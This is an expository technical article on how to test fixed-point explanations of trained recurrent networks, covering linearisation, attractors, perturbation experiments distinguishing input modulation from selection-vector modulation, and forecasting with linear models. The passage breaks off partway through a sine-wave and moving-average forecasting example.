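# Testing fixed-point explanations of recurrent networks by perturbation and reduced models

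## What a fixed-point explanation claims about a network

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time, carrying a summary of the earlier elements from each step to the next. This summary, called the hidden state, is a vector of the activities of the network's units, often a few hundred numbers long. Neuroscientists train these networks on laboratory tasks to get hypotheses about how brain circuits might compute, and engineers have used them for sequential data such as text and speech. Training specifies what the network should output but not how to compute it, so the people who train a network may not know how it works even when it does its task almost perfectly.

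A fixed-point explanation describes a network's behaviour in terms of hidden states that stay unchanged from one step to the next, using a linear approximation of the motion around each. For example, one fixed point may hold one memory, another may hold a second, and a third may lie on the border between them. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) gave a general method for analysing trained networks this way. More recently, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) looks for fixed points in language models that pass their activations through the same block of layers many times. Of the four models it concentrates on, three settle quickly and one, Ouro, keeps drifting.

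A fixed-point explanation can describe a recurrent network accurately and still be wrong about what produces the network's behaviour.

### Where the network stands still

Write the network's update as

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state after step $t$, $x_t$ is the input at that step, and $F$ stands for whatever the network's equations do to combine the two. The output is usually a linear readout, a weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$. A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged under a stated constant input $x^*$:

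$$h^* = F(h^*, x^*).$$

A network's fixed points are defined for a particular constant input, so the network may have quite different fixed points under different steady cues. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) hold the inputs that set the task condition at their actual values and set the inputs that vary from step to step, such as pulses and noise, to zero. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves, with a static input selecting one of 51 frequencies. Each frequency has its own fixed point, which does not exist when the input is absent.

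A slow point is a state that changes so little per step that it acts as a fixed point for the length of the task. To find fixed and slow points, researchers collect states that the network visits during the task and, starting from each one, numerically minimize the squared speed $q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h, x^*) - h\rVert^2$. The search has found a fixed point if $q$ reaches zero, or a slow point if $q$ is very small but not zero.

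Slow points matter because few tasks need permanent memory. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which required it to hold two numbers at once. The network stored them as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. During a trial of about 30 simulated seconds, states on the sheet barely moved. When they ran the network for 1,000 seconds without input, the state drifted visibly across the sheet, in a flow organised by only two true fixed points.

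### Motion near a fixed point

Suppose the state sits a small displacement $\delta_{t-1}$ away from $h^*$, and the input differs from $x^*$ by a small amount $u_t$. Expanding $F$ to first order gives

$$\delta_t \approx J\,\delta_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\,u_t .$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian with respect to the state, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which unit $i$'s next value changes with unit $j$'s current value. $J_{\text{inp}}$ is the corresponding matrix for the inputs. Both depend on the point where one takes the derivatives. The right-hand side is the linear model. Around a slow point, the model also has a constant drift term, which Sussillo and Barak found negligible in practice.

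The approximation is good as long as the term in $J$ is larger than both that drift and the curvature terms that the expansion drops. A true fixed point has no drift, so the approximation is normally good in a small enough neighbourhood around it. The definition of a fixed point does not determine how small that neighbourhood must be.

A right eigenvector of $J$ is a direction $r$ along which the linear model only scales a displacement: $Jr = \lambda r$. After $k$ steps the displacement is $\lambda^k r$. If the eigenvalue $\lambda$ has magnitude below 1 the displacement dies away, if above 1 it grows, and a complex pair of eigenvalues makes it rotate as it does so. (Sussillo and Barak write their networks in continuous time, where the dividing line is a real part of zero and a perfectly held value has eigenvalue 0 instead of 1.)

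The type of a fixed point depends on these eigenvalues. If they all have magnitude below 1, the point is stable and attracts every nearby state, so it can serve as a memory. A saddle point attracts along most directions and repels along one or a few. Saddles with a single repelling direction are especially useful for explaining choices, because states from a large region converge near the saddle and then leave on one side or the other, towards two different stable points. In a line attractor, fixed or slow points form a curve that attracts nearby states. Along the curve the eigenvalue is close to 1, so a state stays where an input has put it, and its position stores a continuous value such as a running total. A ring attractor is a line attractor bent into a circle, which makes it suitable for storing an angle.

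However, small changes to a network's dynamics destroy a perfect continuum of fixed points. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) re-examines a network that holds an angle in memory and that earlier work had described as having a ring of slow points. It finds one stable fixed point and one unstable one, joined into a loop by slow trajectories. A loop of this sort survives small changes to the dynamics. The two descriptions are hard to tell apart over a short memory period, but they predict different states after a longer wait.

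### What one input does, k steps later

The linear model is most useful for calculating what remains of an input after some time. If a network resting at $h^*$ receives one input $u$ and then runs on under $x^*$, the input immediately displaces the state by $J_{\text{inp}}u$. Each later step multiplies this displacement by $J$, so after $k$ more steps it is $J^k J_{\text{inp}}u$.

To see what that power of $J$ does, put the right eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $R$, and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Lambda$. Provided $J$ has a full set of eigenvectors, $J = R\Lambda L$ with $L = R^{-1}$. Multiplying $J$ by itself brings each $L$ up against an $R$, the two cancel, and $J^k = R\Lambda^k L$. The rows of $L$ are the left eigenvectors, written $\ell_a^\top$. Multiplying out gives

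$$J^k J_{\text{inp}}u = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\,\bigl(\ell_a^\top J_{\text{inp}}u\bigr).$$

Each term of the sum describes one mode and is easiest to read from right to left. The input immediately changes the network's state by $J_{\text{inp}}u$. The dot product of this change with the left eigenvector $\ell_a$ is how much it excites mode $a$. The factor $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction of that excitation left after $k$ steps, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which it moves the state. In the linear model, the effects of separate inputs add. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to work out how single words move the state of a network that classifies reviews by sentiment.

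Their paper also turns eigenvalues into durations. Setting $|\lambda|^k$ equal to $e^{-k/\tau}$ gives a time constant

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\bigl|\ln|\lambda|\bigr|}$$

in steps. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, 0.99 gives about 100, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. So an error in the third decimal place of an eigenvalue near 1 can be the difference between a memory that outlasts the task and one that does not.

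When $J$ is symmetric, its left and right eigenvectors are parallel, so the distinction between them doesn't matter. The Jacobians of trained networks are generally not symmetric, so the direction in which a network holds a value differs from the direction in which one must perturb the state to change that value.

### A two-unit example

A network with two units is enough to show this. Let its update be exactly linear, with

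$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and let each unit receive its own input, so that $J_{\text{inp}}$ is the identity. At every step unit 1 keeps its value and adds half of unit 2's, while unit 2 loses half of its own.

The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. The right eigenvectors are $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (1, -1)$, and inverting the matrix they form gives the left eigenvectors $\ell_1 = (1, 1)$ and $\ell_2 = (0, -1)$. Suppose the network receives no input. Every state of the form $(c, 0)$ is then a fixed point, so the horizontal axis is a line attractor, and the network stores a number as a position along this axis. From any state $h$, the network converges to the position $\ell_1 \cdot h$, the sum of the two activities. This sum is the stored value, and it stays constant as the network converges.

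Three displacements from the origin behave as follows.

| Displacement | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | In the end | Stored value $\ell_1 \cdot h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.875, 0.125) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.125, −0.125) | (0, 0) | 0 |

A kick to unit 2 changes the memory exactly as much as an equal kick to unit 1, even though at rest unit 1 holds the entire memory and unit 2 is silent. Someone who recorded the network only at rest might therefore wrongly conclude that unit 2 has nothing to do with the memory. The displacement $(1, -1)$ raises the activity of unit 1 by 1 and is larger than a kick of size 1 to either unit alone, but it has no lasting effect.

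The example also shows that a network's fixed points depend on the stated input and the exact entries of $J$. If unit 1 receives a constant input of 0.1, the network has no fixed points, because the stored value increases by 0.1 at every step. Without that input, if the top-left entry of $J$ is 0.99 instead of 1, the origin is the only fixed point. Nearby states on the axis are then slow points, and a value stored there decays with a time constant of about 100 steps.

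### The flip-flop network

The best-known fixed-point explanation of a trained network concerns the 3-bit flip-flop task. The network has three outputs and three inputs, which are usually zero but occasionally carry a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each output must show the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The three signs can combine in $2^3 = 8$ ways, so the network needs eight memory states and a way to move between them.

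Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on this task. They drove it through all the transitions between memories and started the search from 600 of the states it passed through. The search found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each memory, and lie roughly at the corners of a cube. Two have four unstable directions each. The other 16 are saddles with a single unstable direction. That is more than the 12 edges of a cube, because some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them.

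According to the explanation, the state rests at one of the eight stable points between pulses, and the readout turns its position into the three signs. A pulse pushes the state away from that point. If the push carries it past a saddle on the border between two memories, the state relaxes into the new memory. Otherwise it returns to the old one. Sussillo and Barak supported this explanation for one transition by varying the strength of the pulse, which is a way of perturbing the state. Trajectories released near each of the two points with four unstable directions seemed to link three memories, "with no obvious utility".

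### Four claims in one explanation

A fixed-point explanation consists of four claims: that certain fixed points exist, that the network's states pass near them during the task, that the linear model holds at those states, and that the behaviour depends on the points. People often present evidence for one claim as if it supported the others, but finding fixed points is evidence only that they exist.

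In the flip-flop network, for example, one search with one criterion returned the eight memories, the 16 saddles and the two apparently useless points, and all 26 are genuine solutions of the fixed-point equation. The eigenvalues describe the motion close to each point but don't show whether the network ever goes there. Starting the search from visited states does not help much, because the search moves away from its starting point as it lowers $q$ and can end somewhere the network never comes near. Sussillo and Barak had to run the network and watch it to sort the useful points from the others, and even to judge that a point had "no obvious utility".

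In a network built by hand, one can know in advance which fixed points the task uses. In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018) built a four-unit network for a 2-bit version of the task from two separate pairs of units, one pair per bit. Each pair has five fixed points: two stable, two saddles and one that repels in every direction. Because the pairs do not interact, every combination of their fixed points is a fixed point of the whole network, which makes 25. The task uses 12 of them: the four memories and the eight saddles with one unstable direction. The other 13 are by-products of combining the two pairs. A list of a trained network's fixed points may well include similar by-products, with nothing to distinguish them from the points the task uses.

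The existence of fixed points can also be uninformative because the architecture guarantees it. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that works on an image over a series of internal steps, or ticks. The trained network's fixed points attract strongly, with a median largest eigenvalue magnitude of 0.15. In an untrained copy, every fixed point also attracts, and the median is 0.05. Blayney and colleagues report that randomly initialised looped language models also settle under most of the normalisation schemes they tried, provided the model feeds its original input back in on every pass. Since attraction is present before training in both cases, it cannot by itself be something the network learned in order to do its task.

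Measurements show that a network's states sometimes do not pass near its fixed points. The orbits of the sine-wave network circle at a distance from their fixed points, and Sussillo and Barak remark that the points need not influence them. Even so, the rotation frequency of the linear model at each point closely matched the frequency the network had learned to produce. The linear term was also at least twice the size of the quadratic one along all 51 orbits, so the linear model held far from the fixed points. Distance alone is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a fixed point. In the Continuous Thought Machine, the memory changes at every tick and the fixed point moves with it, so the state sits almost exactly where the fixed point was one tick earlier.

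More often the linear model fails sooner. The tutorial *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* (Pollock, 2020) points out that near an unstable fixed point the model predicts endless exponential growth, whereas the real state soon comes under the influence of another point. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an oscillator with three fixed points, where the linear model works well around each point but fails for the wide loops that enclose all three. In the flip-flop network, every mode decays at a stable memory, so the linear model there returns the state to the same memory after a pulse of any size. It therefore cannot represent a flip, and the explanation of switching has to draw on something beyond it.

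The remaining claim is dependence, which most readers take an explanation to be about. The evidence from ordinary training is encouraging. In a comparison of architectures, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on the flip-flop task. They excluded the fewer than 10% whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, and found much the same arrangement of fixed points and connections in the rest. If the same structure appears regardless of architecture, it is reasonable to suspect that the task requires it.

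But networks can also learn the flip-flop task without stable fixed points at the memory states. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained one that does so, and its outputs are only slightly less clean than usual. During training, they penalised activity from which an ordinarily trained network's activity could be linearly reconstructed. They also used a task in which the network must add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. All the ordinarily trained networks did this with line attractors. A penalised network also had fixed points, but they were unstable and "were not used (at least directly)" to hold the total. Qian and Pehlevan infer this because the trajectories no longer run along the fixed points and the eigenvalues no longer suit storage. Their reading is sensible, though the sine-wave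 orbits are a reason not to rely on the trajectories alone.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They began with 64-unit flip-flop networks that had the usual eight stable points and changed the weights in small steps, correcting after each step to keep the outputs the same. Along undirected walks, a continuous surface with eight regions replaced the eight points. Between pulses the state kept drifting inside its region, mostly in directions that don't affect the readout. Accuracy stayed above 0.999 throughout, so the starting and final networks are practically indistinguishable on the task, but the standard explanation is true only of the starting network.

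## Writing the explanation as predictions that rival explanations do not share

If two networks can do a task equally well by different mechanisms, good performance is no evidence for either mechanism. The same goes for any observation that both mechanisms would produce. So before testing a fixed-point explanation, it helps to write it as a table in which each row lists a claim, what one should observe if it is true, what would refute it, and which rival explanation predicts the same observation. If a plausible rival predicts the same observation, the test can still refute the explanation, but it cannot favour the explanation over that rival.

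### Four predictions about sentiment networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues use a line attractor to explain their sentiment networks. The network receives a review one word at a time, and its position along the line is a running total of the positive and negative words so far. The second column below lists the four predictions they derive from this explanation. The other columns give what each prediction is evidence for, how it could fail, and what else could make it come true.

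| Claim | What one should observe | What would refute it | A rival that predicts the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has a line of memory states that the readout can use | The fixed points lie along a curve, which runs in the direction of the readout weights | Fixed points scattered through the space, or a curve at right angles to the readout weights | A few true fixed points joined by very slow motion |
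| The network holds its total between informative words | Without input, the state soon reaches a nearby fixed point and then barely moves | The state leaves the curve, or moves far along it, within the length of a review | A leaky total that slowly loses the early words |
| Words push the state according to their sentiment | The immediate effects of positive and negative words separate along some direction | The two sets of effects overlap in every direction | Any network that registers the sentiment of single words, even one that soon forgets them |
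| The network adds these pushes up along the line | The left eigenvector of the slowest mode picks up positive and negative words with opposite signs, and the right eigenvector points along the curve | Sentiment words barely excite the slowest mode, or its right eigenvector points away from the curve | A network that keeps such a total but also relies on another process, such as one sensitive to word order |

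All four predictions held up. In the paper's main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve aligned with the readout weights. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network from states it had visited on test reviews and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. Positive and negative words excited the slowest mode with opposite signs, and neutral words hardly excited it.

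Some rivals in the last column are harder to exclude than others. The slowest mode has a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the end of an average review, the first word would therefore keep 84% of its effect if the total were held in the slowest mode, but only 17% if it were held in one of the next two. Moving the same word from the start of a review to the end could distinguish these explanations.

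The evidence on the right eigenvector is weaker than it looks, because the paper compares the eigenvector's alignment with the curve to that of random vectors. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of only about 0.08 with any given direction, so almost any structure in the network would exceed this baseline. A much harder test would draw the random vectors from the space spanned by the two or three directions that account for about 90% of the variance in the network's states. If that space were a plane, the average absolute cosine would be 0.64.

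All four predictions concern the fixed points and the linear model, and none of them is an intervention. Running the network without input comes closest, but that only shows whether the state settles. The four tests therefore cannot rule out the rival in the last row, and there is some evidence for it. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, scores 93.4% on the Yelp reviews, while the three architectures with gates (units that control how much of the old state to keep) score between 95.1% and 95.8%. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that these networks have some further mechanism for phrases such as "not bad". The table needs a row about changing the network's state, to test how much the output depends on the line attractor. For example, pushing the state halfway through a review in a way that strongly excites the slowest mode should shift the final output, while an equally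 large push that does not excite that mode should have no lasting effect.

### How a network ignores an input

Researchers have worked out rival explanations in more detail for a task in which a network must use one input and ignore another. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two monkeys to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour in a display of moving coloured dots, depending on a cue. The same display could therefore require opposite answers. The monkeys largely ignored the irrelevant feature, and the team recorded from the prefrontal cortex to find out how.

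They first worked out what path the population's activity should take under each of three existing ideas. In the first, early selection, irrelevant evidence never reaches the prefrontal cortex. In the second, it does arrive, but the direction in which the input pushes the activity changes with context. In the third, it also arrives, but the direction that represents the choice changes instead. The recordings from one monkey contradicted all three. Strong irrelevant motion moved the activity further along the motion direction than relevant motion of medium strength did, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choices. The directions for motion, colour and choice also stayed nearly the same across contexts. The other monkey's recordings showed the same for motion but were unclear for colour.

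Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on an analogous task to find a mechanism that would fit. In each context, the network had an approximate line attractor along which it accumulated the relevant evidence. (*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* treats this line as a heuristic, not as a strict attractor.) The researchers started the network at a fixed point and gave it a very short pulse of motion input. The pulse immediately moved the state along the line by a similar amount in both contexts. The network's relaxation then carried the state further along the line in the motion context but undid the movement in the colour context.

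The relaxation is always orthogonal to what Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, which is the left eigenvector of the mode that stores the evidence. The matching right eigenvector points along the line attractor. The line's direction hardly changes with context, but the selection vector changes to align with the relevant input and be orthogonal to the irrelevant one. According to this explanation, both inputs reach the network in both contexts, and its recurrent dynamics discard the irrelevant one.

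### Two ways to change a pulse's lasting effect

Let $s$ be the selection vector and $i$ the immediate displacement that a pulse of input causes, written $J_{\text{inp}}u$ earlier. After the other modes have died away, the pulse has moved the state along the line by $s \cdot i$, provided the right eigenvector has length 1. A network that does the task must make $s \cdot i$ larger when the input is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, split this difference into two terms:

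$$\Delta(s \cdot i) = \bar{s} \cdot \Delta i + \Delta s \cdot \bar{i}.$$

The bar denotes the average over the two contexts, and $\Delta$ denotes the value in the relevant context minus the value in the irrelevant one. Multiplying out the right-hand side shows that the equation is an exact identity. The term $\bar{s} \cdot \Delta i$ is input modulation, in which context changes how the pulse displaces the state. The term $\Delta s \cdot \bar{i}$ is selection-vector modulation, in which context changes how the recurrent dynamics act on the displacement. Early selection is the special case of input modulation in which $i$ is zero when the input is irrelevant.

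The split shows that the three ideas Mante and colleagues rejected did not cover every form of input modulation. An input's effect on the choice depends on its overlap with $s$, not with the choice direction as they had assumed, and the two directions can differ greatly. A modest change in the input can therefore remove its effect on the choice while leaving the input plainly visible in the recordings.

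Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 units on a version of the task, and most of them relied mainly on selection-vector modulation. But the researchers could also engineer networks with any mixture of the two terms. These networks also performed the task well, and their average activity followed paths qualitatively like those in the animals. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) reports similar average paths in networks that used only input modulation and in one built to use only selection-vector modulation. These paths therefore belong in the table as an observation that both explanations predict.

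There is a further complication. The share of each term depends on whether one describes the network by its units' net inputs, before the nonlinearity, or by their activities, after it. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs)*, show that the two linear models describe the same trajectories. If $W$ is the matrix of recurrent weights, $u$ the external input to each unit, and $D$ a diagonal matrix of the units' gains (the slopes of their nonlinearities at the fixed point), the two models are

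$$x_{k+1} = WD\,x_k + u_k \quad\text{and}\quad r_{k+1} = DW\,r_k + D\,u_k,$$

where $x$ is the displacement in net inputs and $r$ the displacement in activities. Context shifts the fixed point and so changes the gains. In the equation for activities the gains multiply the input, so input modulation can appear. In the equation for net inputs the input is always $u$, so every difference between contexts appears as selection-vector modulation. Mante and colleagues used net inputs, and their analysis could not have detected input modulation in their network.

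Rank-one networks, whose weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, $W = \alpha\beta^\top$, are an extreme case. When such a network is described by its activities, the recurrent matrix is $DW = (D\alpha)\beta^\top$. Its selection vector is $\beta$ whatever the gains, so all the modulation is input modulation. When the same network is described by its net inputs, all the modulation is selection-vector modulation, as Pagan and colleagues point out in their supplement. (They also classify a published latent-circuit model of the task as using only input modulation.) Anyone who claims that a network uses one kind of modulation should therefore say whether the description is in activities or net inputs. When Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis with activities, they still found mostly selection-vector modulation in trained networks, so the original conclusion about those networks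 essentially holds.

### Recordings that fit both explanations

Pagan and colleagues also trained rats on the task, using sequences of tones instead of moving dots. In one context, a rat had to report whether more tones came from the left or the right, and in the other, whether more were high or low. Because the researchers knew the timing of every tone, they could estimate how the neural response to a single tone developed and compare it across contexts.

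This comparison can detect whether context changes the input parallel to the line, because the two contexts would then differ in position along the line as soon as the tone arrives. If context instead changes the input orthogonally to the line, or changes the selection vector, the difference starts at zero and grows as the network relaxes. The explanation therefore links two measurements that would otherwise be largely unrelated. In a rat whose neural difference grows slowly, context should have little effect on how much a tone counts if the tone comes just before the decision.

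In recordings from seven rats, the speed at which the difference grew varied a lot between rats, and even between the two features in one rat. As the theory predicts, this speed correlated negatively with the matching measure of behaviour ($r = -0.73$). Pagan and colleagues computed the neural measure from the first half of each train of tones and the behavioural measure from the second half, so the correlation could not come from using the same tones for both. This is good evidence against the view that all rats solve the task in the same way. However, selection-vector modulation and the orthogonal kind of input modulation both produce slow growth, and Pagan and colleagues say that they cannot yet tell changes in recurrent dynamics from changes in inputs in the rats.

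Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, met the same problem in the monkey recordings. They fitted linear models directly to the activity, letting only the recurrent dynamics change with context in one class of model and only the input directions in another. They tested the models by leaving out each of the 36 task conditions in turn and predicting the activity in it. The two classes did about equally well, and a model that could change both did no better. A model that could change neither did much worse, so the data show that something changes with context but don't identify what it is.

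They also fitted both classes to a trained network whose external inputs were the same in both contexts by design, and the two classes again fitted equally well. The class with changing inputs needed very many dimensions and extreme amplification to do so, which hinted at a mismatch, but neither class showed any such sign on the monkey data. Predicting held-out activity well is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism, even for a network whose wiring is known.

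Models with changing dynamics and models with changing inputs make different predictions about how activity responds to a push. In simulations, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues pushed the activity early in the trial along directions in which the recorded activity varies most. The effect of many of these pushes grew before it decayed in the models with changing dynamics, but decayed without growing first in the models with changing inputs. This difference was consistent across 100 fits of each class. Briefly switching off one of the sensory inputs produced only subtle differences between the classes.

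### Two networks that only a push tells apart

A small example shows why a push can distinguish explanations that recordings of the memory cannot. Networks P and Q each have two units, and position along the first axis is the memory. When the input is relevant, both networks have selection vector $s = (1, 1)$ and input $i = (0, 1)$, so a pulse changes the memory by $s \cdot i = 1$. When the input is irrelevant, P's selection vector changes to $(1, 0)$, while Q's input changes to $(0, 0)$.

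| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ when the input is irrelevant | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| $i$ when the input is irrelevant | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Lasting effect of the irrelevant input, $s \cdot i$ | 0 | 0 |
| Selection-vector modulation, $\Delta s \cdot \bar{i}$ | 1 | 0 |
| Input modulation, $\bar{s} \cdot \Delta i$ | 0 | 1 |
| Lasting effect of a state push of (0, 1) in the irrelevant context | 0 | 1 |

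Both networks can be versions of the earlier two-unit network, in which unit 2 feeds into unit 1 as its own activity dies away. In the irrelevant context, P cuts the connection from unit 2 to unit 1. A push of $(0, 1)$ then becomes $(0, 0.5)$, $(0, 0.25)$ and so on, decaying to zero without reaching the memory. Q keeps its recurrent connections and cuts the input to unit 2 instead. A direct push bypasses that cut, so the state ends at $(1, 0)$, as it would in the relevant context.

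Without the push, the memory behaves identically in the two networks. A relevant pulse raises unit 1 gradually from 0 towards 1, and an irrelevant pulse leaves it at 0, so the difference between contexts grows at the same speed in P and Q. Recording unit 2 would distinguish these two networks, because irrelevant input excites it only in P, but this test is not reliable in general. If Q's irrelevant input were $(-1, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, it would excite unit 2 at full strength and still have no lasting effect, because $(1, 1) \cdot (-1, 1) = 0$.

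For a trained network, the prediction also has to specify that the push is added to the activities, after the nonlinearity. The input weights of such a network are usually fixed, and context changes the displacement $i$ only through the gains of the units. A push added to the net inputs would pass through the same gains as the sensory input. A network that works like Q would then not respond to the push either, and the experimenter would mistake it for one that works like P.

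### Choices to fix in advance

If researchers decide how to score a prediction after seeing the results, they can often find some version of the test that the explanation passes.

The outcome measure is the easiest of these to underrate. When Soldado-Magraner and colleagues averaged the effects of their simulated pushes over all the fits, the two classes of model hardly differed along the decision direction but differed clearly in the size of the displacement in the whole space. In the example of P and Q, the change in the memory is a better measure than the size of the whole displacement. It should be measured after the other modes have died away, because a push of $(0, 1)$ does not immediately change unit 1 in either network. The table should list how many steps after the push to take the measurement.

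The predictions also need a numerical effect size, since trained networks may well mix the two mechanisms. One option is to push the state by the displacement that the relevant input causes, then divide the lasting effect in the irrelevant context by that in the relevant context. The ratio is 0 for selection-vector modulation (P) and 1 for input modulation (Q). Researchers might decide beforehand to count a ratio below 0.2 as support for P, one above 0.8 as support for Q, and anything between as a mixture.

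A null result in P would be weak evidence if no push of that size could change the memory. Applying the same push in the relevant context, where it should change the memory by 1, rules this out. Any push of that size might also change the memory, so the test needs a matched control: a push of the same length at the same moment, in a direction orthogonal to the selection vector. For Q, that direction is $(1, -1)$, scaled to length 1.

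Using held-out inputs avoids testing an explanation on the same data used to form it. For the sentiment networks, this means choosing the direction of the push with one set of words and reviews and measuring its effect on others. The held-out set should include cases where rival explanations make different predictions, such as reviews full of negations, for which simply adding up positive and negative words gives the wrong answer.

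Researchers should also decide how many networks to train, which of them to analyse, and how to report exceptions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed the best-performing network for each architecture and dataset. One ungated network trained on the Yelp reviews had an unstable oscillation, which the line-attractor explanation does not predict. Training more networks shows how often ordinary training produces a mechanism, but ordinary training may never produce a rival mechanism. The 40 ordinarily trained networks of Qian and Pehlevan all used line attractors, even with four scales of initial weights, and Pagan and colleagues had to engineer the mixtures of mechanisms that training rarely produced. Researchers should therefore include at least one network built or trained to use the rival mechanism, to check that the test can distinguish the two.

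## Forecasting the network's responses with the linear model

Once researchers have chosen a fixed point and computed the Jacobians there, they can use the linear model to predict the state that should follow any input, without any fitting. They can then run the network to check the prediction. This tests whether the linear model holds at the states the network visits. It can't show that the behaviour depends on the fixed point, because forecasting doesn't change the network.

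### The procedure

A forecasting test has five steps.

1. Choose the expansion point, which is the fixed or slow point, together with its constant input, at which to take the derivatives.
2. Choose input sequences that played no part in finding the fixed points.
3. Predict one step. Start the linear model from the network's actual state, predict the next state and record the error. Then go back to the actual state before predicting again.
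4. Predict many steps without correction. Start the linear model from the network's state once, then use each prediction as the starting point for the next.
5. Compare the network and the model by their hidden states, their outputs and their decisions.

The rule for choosing the expansion point should be set in advance, for example "the fixed point nearest to the current state". In the sine-wave network, the four slowest oscillations had two fixed points each. Sussillo and Barak used the one in the middle of the orbit because the other 47 oscillations worked that way. This choice is sensible, but they made it after analysing the points. The constant input also has to be chosen. A zero input doesn't correspond to any word, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated their sentiment analysis around the average word and got the same results.

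Step 5 has three comparisons because their results can disagree. A large error in the hidden state does not affect the output if it lies in a direction the readout does not use, but even a tiny error can reverse a decision when the output is close to the threshold.

### Checking that the linear term dominates

Sussillo and Barak check the approximation by comparing the terms of a Taylor expansion. They work in continuous time, so let $G(x)$ be the velocity of the state at $x$. Near an expansion point $x^*$,

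$$G(x^*+\delta) = G(x^*) + G'(x^*)\,\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G''(x^*)\,\delta + \dots$$

At a slow point, the displacement $\delta$ must be large enough for the linear term to exceed the constant term, and small enough for it to exceed the quadratic term.

In one of the paper's two-variable examples, the velocities are $x_2 - x_1^2 - 0.55$ and $x_1 - x_2$. They are never both zero, so there is no fixed point. The motion is slowest near $(0.5, 0.65)$, where the constant term is $(-0.15, -0.15)$. The Jacobian there has eigenvalue −2 along $(1,-1)$ and 0 along $(1,1)$. The paper prints −√2 for the first eigenvalue, which appears to be a slip. For a displacement of length $d$ along $(1,-1)$, the linear term has size $2d$, the constant term 0.21 and the quadratic term $d^2/2$, so the linear term is the largest for any $d$ between about 0.11 and 4. For a displacement along $(1,1)$, the linear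 term is zero, so the check that it is the largest term fails at every distance.

The same thing happens along any line attractor. The state hardly moves in the direction that stores the memory, so the linear term is nearly zero there, and even a very small constant term can exceed it. In that direction, it is more useful to calculate how far the neglected terms move the state over the whole task. For example, a drift of 0.001 per step changes a stored value by 0.175 in 175 steps.

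Writing the network in discrete time can hide this problem, because the linear term $J\delta$ then includes the displacement itself and is rarely small. Consider a single unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1})$ and no input. The origin is an exact fixed point with eigenvalue 1, and the constant and quadratic terms are zero. The linear model therefore predicts that a stored value of 0.5 will not change, but the value falls to 0.46 after one step and to 0.09 after 175. The cubic term, which the check ignores, causes this loss of four fifths of the stored value. The Taylor check is therefore a useful screen, but it can't replace running the forecast for as long as the task lasts.

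### Forecasting sine waves and moving averages

The sine-wave network has 200 units, and its 51 target frequencies are evenly spaced between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per unit of time. At each of the 51 fixed points, the linear model has two unstable directions, which belong to a complex pair of eigenvalues. The imaginary part of this pair gives the rotation frequency, which Sussillo and Barak found to match the target frequency.

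This is a strong result about frequency, because the eigenvalues come from points that the orbits never visit. However, the linear model at an unstable point predicts a spiral that grows forever, while the network's output keeps an amplitude of 1. Something nonlinear must limit the growth, and the Taylor check is consistent with this, since the quadratic term could be up to half the size of the linear one.

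Sussillo and Barak used linear models to simulate whole transitions in the moving-average network. When a new pulse arrives, this network has to store the new value as the latest and move the old latest value into the place of the one before. They took 2,000 slow points from the sheet of states that holds the two values. They ran the full network through the one-second pulse, then copied its state at the end of the pulse into a chain of linear models. At each time step, the chain used the linear model of the slow point nearest its current state. The chain and the network then ran separately for 20 seconds.

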